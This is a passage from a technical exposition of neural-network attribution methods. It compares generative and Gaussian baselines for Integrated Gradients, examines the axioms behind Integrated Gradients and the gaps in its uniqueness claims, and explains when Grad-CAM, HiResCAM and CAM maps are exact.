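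In practice they train a flow model, a network that gives the direction and speed in which to move each point so that noise gradually becomes an image. To explain a photograph, they run the flow backwards to noise, which serves as the baseline, then run it forwards again and add up the classifier's gradients along the way.

They report that a second round of training for the flow made the explanations more stable. The rank correlation of the scores between flows trained from different random starting points rose from 0.66 to 0.88. This helps anyone committed to a flow model, but Integrated Gradients with a fixed black baseline doesn't have this variation because it has no generator to train.

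The deletion test replaces the highest-scored pixels with black first and tracks the classifier's output, so a lower score is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the flow paths scored 0.456 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.670. On the face photographs of CelebA-HQ, the two were almost equal, at 0.184 and 0.188. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method is competitive, which fits these figures.

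These comparisons change the baseline and the path together, as does Zhuo and Ge's *IG2* (2024), which builds both from gradients of a counterfactual example. Zhang and colleagues did run a separate test on part of CIFAR-10 in which they kept the noise baseline and replaced the flow's curve with a straight line:

| Path and baseline | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
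| Straight line, original baseline | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Flow's curve, flow's baseline | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
| Straight line, flow's baseline | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

An insertion test restores the pixels with the highest attributions first, and a higher test score is better. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new baseline, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the curved path had no consistent advantage. Their theory predicts this, because under ideal transport each noise image moves to its photograph in a straight line, which makes the method ordinary Integrated Gradients with a specially chosen baseline.

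### Separating the baseline from the path

Kavak and Wachinger also separated the choice of baseline from the choice of path, on a larger scale. They write any path as a straight line between its endpoints plus a deviation that is 0 at both ends. An experimenter can then set the deviation to 0 without changing the baseline, or change the baseline while keeping the path straight.

They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of cats and dogs, and 1,020 of flowers. On each set they explained the correct class's logit for two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2. They compared fifteen methods, by their count, on nine metrics. Five metrics, including deletion and insertion, measure faithfulness in the change sense. Three measure whether the scores fall on the object. These three don't measure faithfulness in the location sense, because a network may well rely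 on the background. The last measures whether the map changes when the experimenter explains a different class.

Two models represented generative methods: PixelDiT, a flow model with fairly straight paths, and a diffusion model, which turns noise into images along more curved paths. The proposed method needs no generator. It draws each colour value of the baseline from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on a scale where −1 is black and 1 is white, and sets values outside that range to the nearest limit. About 16% of the values therefore become exactly black, so a single draw does not fully remove baseline blindness. The full method averages straight-line scores over 16 draws.

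Averaged over the six combinations of photographs and network, the results for the path-based methods were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Expected Gradients, training images | 0.174 | 0.372 |
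| Diffusion model's path | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| PixelDiT's path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Straight line, 1 Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 16 random paths, 1 Gaussian baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| Straight lines, 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The fall in the deletion score from 0.264 with the black baseline to 0.090 with 16 baselines overstates the effect of the baseline, because the version with 16 baselines used 1,600 steps and the one with the black baseline used 100. A single Gaussian baseline with 100 steps lowered the score to 0.127, nearly four-fifths of that fall, and beat the black baseline in all six combinations. The version with 16 baselines ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two, behind gradient times input on one and Guided Integrated Gradients on the other.

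The test may have helped the Gaussian baselines. Kavak and Wachinger replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, to avoid favouring methods that use black. But the Gaussian values also average to a mid-grey close to that colour. A black baseline gives scores for a change from black, while the test measured the effect of a change to roughly grey. Those two changes can rank pixels differently even in a linear model.

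### Where curved paths won

To isolate the effect of the path, Kavak and Wachinger compared each generated path with a straight line between the same endpoints. They then kept the lines straight and gave each photograph a noise baseline that the generator had produced for another photograph. Finally, they compared a straight line from a fresh Gaussian baseline with the full generative method. The flower photographs had no object outlines, which three of the metrics require, so each comparison involved 48 statistical tests per generator.

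| Comparison | Generator | Simpler option won | No difference detected | Generative option won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or generated path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line or generated path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Another photograph's baseline or its own | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Another photograph's baseline or its own | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Gaussian baseline or full generative method | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
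| Gaussian baseline or full generative method | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

For the diffusion model, the straight line was clearly better, winning on deletion and insertion in all six combinations. For PixelDiT, the curved path won more often, and all ten of the straight line's wins were on class sensitivity or finding the object. On the five faithfulness metrics, the curved path won 11 of 30 tests and the straight line won none. Six of those 11 wins were on monotonicity correlation, which measures whether groups of pixels with higher scores have larger effects on the output. The curved path averaged 0.277 on this metric, and the straight line averaged 0.241.

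Kavak and Wachinger conclude that curved paths bring no consistent gain. Their results support that, but don't show that straightening a path is always harmless. They also note that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove the paths perform equally. For PixelDiT, the differences were often tiny. On deletion, for example, the curved path averaged 0.136 and the straight line 0.137.

The evidence against pairing each photograph with its own generated noise is more consistent. Swapping the baselines between photographs improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of photographs, network and generator. Kavak and Wachinger infer that the generative models were mostly computationally intensive sources of random noise, which seems right for these two generators.

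Varying the path can clearly help, even if a generator adds little, so their further conclusion that path design is overrated is too strong. They compared 16 straight lines from different Gaussian baselines with 16 random paths from one such baseline. On a random path, each pixel changes at its own irregular rate. Using different baselines did better in 40 of 48 tests and worse in one. But on deletion, averaging over random paths improved the score from 0.127 to 0.099, about three-quarters of the improvement from averaging over baselines.

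### What the comparison left out

Kavak and Wachinger did not test the methods that use variational autoencoders, including *Manifold Integrated Gradients* and those of Kim and colleagues, and they call this an open question. Their comparison also omits Kim and Lee's spectral paths and uses existing generators instead of the flows that Zhang and colleagues trained.

Kavak and Wachinger criticise two diffusion methods without running them. *Denoising Diffusion Path*, from 2024, uses a diffusion model because the images along an ordinary path drift away from the training data and add noise to the scores. They say its published algorithm averages the gradients but leaves out the distance moved at each step. For F(x) = x, with baseline 0 and input 1/2, it would break completeness by returning a score of 1 when the output changed by only 1/2.

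One objection to Diffusion Integrated Gradients (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) is that it steers its paths with a network trained to predict almost the same insertion-minus-deletion measure used to evaluate it. In the paper's experiments, the method still reached 96–99% of its best score without steering, and averaging over many paths mattered more than steering them.

Kavak and Wachinger's results all come from photographs, so the success of Gaussian noise may not carry over to executables. A value halfway between two colours is another colour, but a value halfway between two bytes of a program has no comparable meaning.

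## What the axioms of Integrated Gradients prove

Every path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the right total, so completeness does not justify the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for an experiment that could tell good attribution methods from bad ones, but they could not think of one that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving network and a misbehaving method. For example, if a test alters the highest-scored pixels and the output falls, the method may have found the important pixels, or the output may have fallen because the altered picture is unlike any the network was trained on. They instead justified the straight line with axioms, which are properties they thought every attribution method should have. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for any dataset.

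"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also claims that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms. That claim is false as stated, and the corrected versions need stronger assumptions.

### The five axioms besides completeness

Write Aᵢ(x, x′, F) for the score that a method gives to part i of the input x, with baseline x′ and output F.

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one part and give different outputs, that part gets a nonzero score. In symbols, if xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ, xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other j, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) ≠ 0. For F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), x₁ must get a nonzero score.
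- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = Aᵢ(x, x′, G). A network that computes 2x and one that computes x + x must get the same score for x.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores, so Aᵢ(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·Aᵢ(x, x′, F) + b·Aᵢ(x, x′, G). If F gives x₁ a score of 1 and G gives it 3, the average of the two networks gives it 2.
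- Dummy: if F does not depend on xᵢ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0. The investor's age, which had a coefficient of 0, must score 0.
- Symmetry: suppose that swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F. If xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = Aⱼ(x, x′, F). For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the two scores must be equal.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms wherever its integral exists. Networks that compute the same function F get the same attributions because the method uses only F's gradients. Linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, and dummy holds because an input that F ignores has a slope of 0 everywhere. Symmetry holds because two inputs that start equal and end equal stay equal along a straight line, so a function symmetric in them has the same slope for both.

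Sundararajan and colleagues derive sensitivity from completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this works only if an input that does not change always scores 0, so that when only one input changes, it receives the whole difference in output. Integrated Gradients meets that condition, as does any method that uses a monotone path, on which each input moves in only one direction. A path with a detour can break sensitivity. The route for x₁·x₂ from (0, 1) through (0, 0) did so by giving a score of 0 to x₁, the only input that differed from its baseline value.

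### Which rival methods break which axiom

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity because of saturation, as the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) showed at x = 2. For the other methods, Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function, because the expressions inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0.

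Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation violate the sensitivity axiom on f. Both methods send a signal backwards from the output to the inputs and discard it at a ReLU if it is negative. When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative, so both methods discard it and give x₂ a score of 0.

DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid saturation by using whole changes instead of slopes, but they violate implementation invariance. DeepLift compares each internal value with its value at the baseline. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the expression inside f's outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so each unit of change inside counts as half a unit of output. In g, the expression inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the output also rises by 1, so each unit counts as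 a full unit of output.

| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLift | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

All four pairs add up to 1, the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLift's result because training can produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on factors such as the random starting point, and they don't want the explanation to depend on which weights training produced.

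### The 2017 argument for the straight line

Their argument for uniqueness has two steps, and the first comes from economics. Suppose several people share the cost of a project. Each xᵢ is one person's demand, F(x) is the total cost, and the scores are the shares of the bill. In 2004 the economist Eric Friedman characterised the ways of dividing the bill that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. They are exactly the monotone path methods and averages of them. Sundararajan and colleagues took this theorem to cover neural networks as well. (Integrated Gradients itself corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.)

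The second step uses symmetry to choose among the paths. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with the product x₁·x₂. For a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area of the unit square below the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal gives both inputs a score of 1/2, but the curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3, which violates symmetry.

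A path that runs below the diagonal at first and above it later could still divide the square into equal areas. To exclude such paths, the proof replaces the product with a symmetric function that changes only during one stretch of the path, where one input is ahead of the other. The lagging input then gets the higher score, and the difference remains because the function is constant on the rest of the path. Lerma and Lucas found that the 2017 version of this function has two conflicting definitions in one region, but later proofs avoid the error.

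Sundararajan and colleagues claimed only that Integrated Gradients is unique among methods that use a single path. They acknowledged that the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over many paths, satisfies the same axioms.

### Why the cost-sharing theorem does not carry over

Friedman's theorem assumes conditions that fit cost sharing better than classification. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, never falls when someone demands more, and varies smoothly with demand. The baseline is always zero demand, and nobody's share is negative. But part of a file can lower the "malicious" logit, a ReLU network is not differentiable where its linear pieces meet, and some attribution scores must be negative if the output falls below its baseline value.

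Lundstrom and colleagues show that the difference matters with a small counterexample. Take F = x₁·x₂ on the unit square, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and follow a path through three sides of the square:

| Stretch of the path | Score added to x₁ | Score added to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | −1 |

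The method that uses this path satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but it is not an average of monotone path methods. F never decreases as either input grows, so its slopes are never negative, and on a monotone upward path the movements are never negative either. Each score on such a path adds up products of the two, so no average of these scores can include the −1 that this method gives. The axioms therefore admit methods that the 2017 claim excluded.

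Friedman's work on cost sharing excludes this method because it covers only rules that never give anyone a negative share. Sundararajan and colleagues dropped that restriction when they moved to neural networks and did not replace it.

If the path is unrestricted, the scores can be absurd. Lundstrom and colleagues also consider paths that go clockwise around the square several times before following the diagonal to (1, 1). Each lap adds 1 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 1 from the score of x₂. After 100 laps the scores are 100.5 and −99.5, which correctly add up to 1.

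Two uniqueness claims from 2020 have the same gap, one of them in the paper that introduced Blur Integrated Gradients. So does *Interpretability*, a forum post that recommends Integrated Gradients for a network's internal activations. The post applies Friedman's theorem directly, then adds an axiom about changes of coordinates to single out the straight-line path.

### What one more axiom restores

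Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if F never decreases as inputs move from their baseline values towards their final values. Integrating along the path around three sides of the square violates this axiom.

For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the total non-decreasing, like the cost functions in Friedman's theorem. This is always possible on a bounded set of inputs, because the slopes of a smooth function have a lower limit there. For example, F = x₁ − x₁·x₂ falls as x₂ rises, but F + x₂ has slopes of 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, which are never negative on the unit square. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Dummy and completeness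 determine the scores of the added linear function, and linearity allows us to subtract them to get the scores of the original function.

Another theorem extends the result to networks with ReLU and max layers, as long as almost none of the paths run along boundaries where the network isn't differentiable.

The repaired theorem allows many different attributions. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), weighted averages of the two routes that raise one input at a time can divide the credit in any proportion, so an analyst could report 0.9 and 0.1 without violating any of the four axioms. Adding symmetry forces 1/2 each here, but it doesn't rule out either Integrated Gradients or Shapley-Shubik, which gave different attributions for min(x₁, x₂).

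It is also unclear whether paths should always be monotone. When an image moves steadily from baseline to input, the value of a neuron inside the network can rise and then fall. Researchers who attribute an output to internal neurons add up gradients along such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone path methods are useful. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods, monotone or not.

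Zhang and colleagues take one smooth path as given and prove that only the standard path formula satisfies their axioms for attribution along that path. They say the remaining question is which path to use.

### Other paths that respect symmetry

The second step of the 2017 argument also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas observe that symmetry applies only when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same final value. The path must then keep the two inputs equal throughout. In all other cases, symmetry does not constrain the path, so the path need not be straight. For the same reason, Integrated Gradients can give the inputs of min(x₁, x₂) scores of 1 and 0 at (1, 3) without violating symmetry.

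Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a monotone example for inputs between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Only inputs that change by the same amount have the same exponent and move together. For the product x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), the exponents are 1 and 1/4, so x₂ makes most of its change early. The resulting scores are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, while Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.25.

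A stronger version of the axiom still does not force a method to follow the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that swapping the values of two symmetric features, in both the input and the baseline, swaps their scores. A method can satisfy this and still take a different path for one pair of endpoints and its mirror image, while following the straight line for all others.

These examples are artificial, and Lerma and Lucas don't consider them a reason to abandon straight-line paths. But adaptive methods used in practice can also preserve symmetry. The appendix of *Guided Integrated Gradients* proves that symmetric inputs get equal scores if they stay equal along its path. The method does not satisfy linearity, because its path depends on the network, and the path for a sum of two networks may differ from the paths for each of them.

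### Four ways to single out Integrated Gradients

In the same paper, which they first circulated in 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four sets of assumptions under which only Integrated Gradients remains.

| Distinctive assumption | What else the theorem needs | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry with affine scale invariance | The method uses one monotone path | Smooth and ReLU |
| Proportionality | Affine scale invariance, linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | Smooth and ReLU |
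| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy | Smooth; ReLU too if non-decreasing positivity is added |
| Credit in proportion to powers | Continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth only |

"Smooth" here means analytic, so a Taylor series represents the function near every point. For ReLU networks, the theorems apply where the integral in Integrated Gradients exists.

Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when an input's units change, for example when an engineer converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the network to match. This repairs the symmetry argument. We can rescale every input that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1. All those inputs then share a baseline value and a final value, so symmetry applies to every pair and they must all move together. The bent path above fails because doubling the scale of x₂ would change its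 exponent from 1/4 to 1.

Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's score is proportional to its value. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64, so the scores must be 16 and 48. Shapley-Shubik instead gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the requirement looks more sensible for investors who pool their money than for machine learning. A classifier's output rarely depends only on the sum of its pixel or byte values.

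Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope for one input is nowhere larger than the slope for another, its score per unit of change from the baseline must not be larger either. In the investment model, with a baseline of zero, the slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment must score at least as much per dollar as the first. The same rule applies when the two slopes come from different networks. The axiom also requires any input that equals its baseline value to score 0. This makes baseline blindness part of the axiom, so an analyst who considers it a fault has a reason to reject the axiom.

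The fourth theorem requires a method to divide the score for a product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, while Shapley-Shubik gives each half. The theorem also requires that, as Taylor polynomials approach a function, their scores approach the function's scores. A separate result connects this to ReLU networks. If we replace each ReLU with a softplus, a smooth curve, and bring that curve closer and closer to the ReLU, the Integrated Gradients scores approach those of the original network, provided that almost none of the line lies on a crease.

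Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the 100-to-1 division equitable and the equal one naive. If the scores are judged by how much the output changes when an input changes, the better division depends on the change. Lowering x₁ by 1% lowers the output by about 63%, while lowering x₂ by 1% lowers it by only 1%, so the unequal scores fit this change better. But setting either input to 0 removes the whole output, which supports equal scores.

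Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They are right about the division of credit in such examples, but an analyst still has to test definite claims, such as what would happen if someone overwrote certain bytes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and they suggest using the distinctive axioms to recognise when Integrated Gradients is preferable. All four theorems take the baseline as given, so none of them helps to choose it.

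Researchers still use the 2017 axioms to check new methods. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, from October 2026, checks its method against each property and reports that it fails one. Some of the other proofs need extra conditions on the causal structure that the user supplies.

### When a small change in the input reverses the scores

None of the axioms requires similar inputs to get similar scores. Lundstrom and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients can fail to do this in a ReLU network. Their example is F = |x₁ − x₂|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With baseline (0, 0), two nearby inputs give:

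| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |

The two outputs are equal, but both scores change sign and move by about 2. Bringing the inputs closer together does not shrink the jump. This happens because the lines from the baseline to the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the crease at x₁ = x₂. Raising x₁ lowers the output on one side and raises it on the other. The signs match the slopes, but someone comparing heatmaps for two almost identical files could easily mistake the reversal for a change in what the network was doing.

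Smooth gradients prevent such jumps. Suppose that the slope for input i never exceeds M in size, and that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. If input i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that

|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(z)| ≤ (M + L × |bᵢ − aᵢ| / 2) × ‖x − z‖

for any two inputs x and z with the same baseline, where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between them. A function whose changes have a fixed multiple of this kind as their limit is called Lipschitz continuous. For the product x₁·x₂ on the unit square, M and L are both 1, so moving the input by 0.01 can change a score by at most 0.015.

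The guarantee weakens as L grows. A network with softplus units has smooth gradients, but as the softplus approaches a ReLU, its bend sharpens and L can grow without limit. So replacing each ReLU with a close smooth approximation is not enough to make the scores stable in practice.

### Which sense of faithfulness the axioms secure

The only sense that the axioms fully secure is the sum sense, through completeness.

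In the change sense, the axioms cover two special cases. First, a part of the input that never affects the output scores 0, by the dummy axiom, though a part that scores 0 may still affect the output, as baseline blindness shows. Second, if only one part of the input differs from the baseline, its score equals the change in output exactly. When many parts differ, the axioms don't guarantee how closely the scores match the effect of removing a few of those parts.

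The location sense conflicts with implementation invariance. A network that computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + x₂ uses x₁, but it always gives the same output as one that returns x₂. Any method that satisfies implementation invariance must therefore give both networks the same scores, and under the dummy axiom the score of x₁ is 0. To find out which positions entered the computation, an analyst needs a method that uses the network's internal values, because the function from inputs to outputs is the same for both networks.

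## Computing Grad-CAM and knowing when its map is guaranteed

Grad-CAM uses values from inside the network, so it can in principle show which positions entered the computation. Analysts can run it on any convolutional layer of any convolutional network, but the proof that its map is right about positions covers only the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a particular way.

### The procedure

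Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map as follows:

1. Choose a class and take its logit, y.
2. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and run the input through the network to get that layer's feature maps. Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p.
3. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every value in those maps.
4. Average the gradient over the Z positions of each map. This gives one weight per map, αₖ = (1/Z) × Σₚ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p).
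5. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results position by position, and replace negative values with 0. The score at position p is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p)).
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the input.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with two positions each, A₁ = (4, 0) and A₂ = (1, 5), and their gradients are (1, 3) and (−1, −1). Averaging each map's gradients gives weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 2 × (4, 0) − 1 × (1, 5) = (7, −5), and setting the negative value to zero gives (7, 0). Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which is far less computation than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps.

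Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes. They tested this choice by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region of each map and comparing it with the labelled object. Keeping the negative values raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%, which is a good reason to drop them when the aim is to find an object. In a detector with two classes, though, the negative positions may hold the evidence for "benign", which an analyst would want to see. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest recovering this evidence by reversing the sign of every gradient. In the example, this gives (−7, 5) before the last step and (0, 5) after it, so the map now shows the position that lowered the logit.

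For display, people usually also rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to 1, which hides how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the VGG network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the map for "boxer" still picked out the dog. They present this as robustness, and the map is robust for locating the dog, but it doesn't help explain why the network stopped answering "boxer".

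### The evidence from 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues originally tested faithfulness in the change sense. They covered one patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the class score changed, which produced a reference occlusion map. They did this for 2,510 images from the validation set of PASCAL VOC 2007, which contains photographs of everyday objects and animals. They then used rank correlation to compare how each method and the occlusion map ranked the parts of an image, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

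| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM). The c-MWP method passes probabilities back from the class to the image.

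Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. Their comparison supports this for only one kind of change, and a correlation of 0.254 is weak. The reference also depends on the size of the covering patch. They tried six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels across, and preferred 35 because its maps looked both sharp and smooth. CAM's figure is harder to interpret because CAM needs a network with a different ending, which has to be retrained. The proof below shows that CAM's map exactly reflects how such a network adds up its score, yet CAM did worse here than Grad-CAM, so the test does not measure faithfulness in the location sense.

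Selvaraju and colleagues provide a more convincing case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on new images. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was judging by gender. They counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. No proof guarantees the map for this network, a VGG, but they could check what the maps suggested by examining the data and retraining.

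### A network that Grad-CAM misrepresents

Suppose a network has a single feature map with two positions, both with the value 2, and its last layer multiplies them by 3 and −1. The logit is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, with the first position contributing 6 and the second −2.

The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, here (3, −1). Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 1 and multiplies the feature map by that average, which gives (2, 2). On the heatmap, both positions look equally helpful, although the second lowered the logit. The two scores add up to 4, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

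HiResCAM, the variant that Draelos and Carin proposed, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each gradient by the value at the same position and then adds up over the feature maps:

H(p) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p) × Aₖ(p)

In the example, this gives (3 × 2, −1 × 2) = (6, −2), which is correct.

Averaging the gradients causes these errors because it leaves only one number for each feature map. Multiplying a map by one number can strengthen it, weaken it or reverse all its signs, but can't change its pattern. If the later layers treat the top of a feature map differently from the bottom, Grad-CAM loses that difference. In a network with hundreds of feature maps, the errors may partly cancel, but the method doesn't ensure this.

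### The proof for one final layer

Draelos and Carin prove HiResCAM correct for any network in which the last feature maps go straight into one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight wₖ(p) for each feature map and position, plus a constant b called the bias:

y = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ(p) × Aₖ(p) + b

The gradient of y with respect to Aₖ(p) is therefore wₖ(p). Putting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives

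H(p) = Σₖ wₖ(p) × Aₖ(p)

These are exactly the terms that position p adds to the logit. Adding up over all positions gives

y = Σₚ H(p) + b

So HiResCAM takes the products the network itself adds up to compute the class score and totals them at each position. The result is exact, however the earlier layers computed the feature maps.

Since the last step is a linear model of the feature maps, HiResCAM is faithful to that step in all three senses. Its scores add up to the logit minus the bias. A nonzero score means the position contributed. Setting all the feature maps to 0 at position p lowers the logit by exactly H(p).

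Each of these statements holds before the negative scores are dropped. Dropping them turns (6, −2) into (6, 0), which no longer adds up to 4, and makes it look as if the network didn't use the second position. Even in the full scores, a position the network used can score 0, for example when one feature map contributes 10 there and another contributes −10.

### When Grad-CAM shares the guarantee

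Many networks average each feature map to a single number before the last layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that this makes it easy to trace a class score back to positions. The last layer then has only one weight wₖ for each feature map, and the logit is

y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σₚ Aₖ(p) + b

Their method, CAM, multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the maps, so the score at position p is Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p). They set the bias to 0 after finding that this made little or no difference to classification accuracy.

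In this architecture, the gradient with respect to Aₖ(p) is wₖ/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing. Before negatives are dropped, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical scores, which equal CAM's scores divided by Z. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 removes the factor of 1/Z.

Another network averages the same feature map, (2, 2), to 2 and multiplies the average by a single weight of 2. The logit is again 4 and the gradient is 1 at both positions, so Grad-CAM again gives (2, 2). This time the map is right, because the two positions contributed equally. Since Grad-CAM returns the same map for two networks that work differently, an analyst has to look at the layers after the feature map to know whether to trust it.

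| How the network ends | Examples | Exact at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then one fully connected layer (the CAM architecture) | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM |
| One fully connected layer, without averaging | Variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that Draelos and Carin built | HiResCAM |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG, AlexNet | None of these |

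The name of a network is not quite enough to tell whether its Grad-CAM map is guaranteed, because people often replace the final layers when they adapt a network to a new task. The proofs concern the values that enter the averaging step or the last layer, so if the network applies a ReLU or a normalisation after its last convolution, an analyst must take the feature maps after that operation.

Zhou and colleagues gave VGG and AlexNet the CAM architecture by removing their fully connected layers, adding a convolutional layer and retraining. VGG's top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error down to 44.9%. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to avoid this loss of accuracy. Retraining also doesn't help explain the decisions of a network already in use, because the map would describe the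 retrained network.

### Distances, judgements and overlap

Draelos and Carin measured how much the averaging matters in trained networks. They tested their own variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, in which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ, on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012. For each of the 20 classes, they report the average distance between a method's map and the locations that the network used.

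HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class and both networks by construction, because Draelos and Carin defined the locations used as the terms that each position adds to the logit, and HiResCAM's map consists of those terms. Grad-CAM's distances could also have been close to 0, but they ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet variant. It is hard to say how bad a distance of 3 is, since the figures come without a scale such as the distance for a random map. They still show that the errors from averaging don't cancel out in practice.

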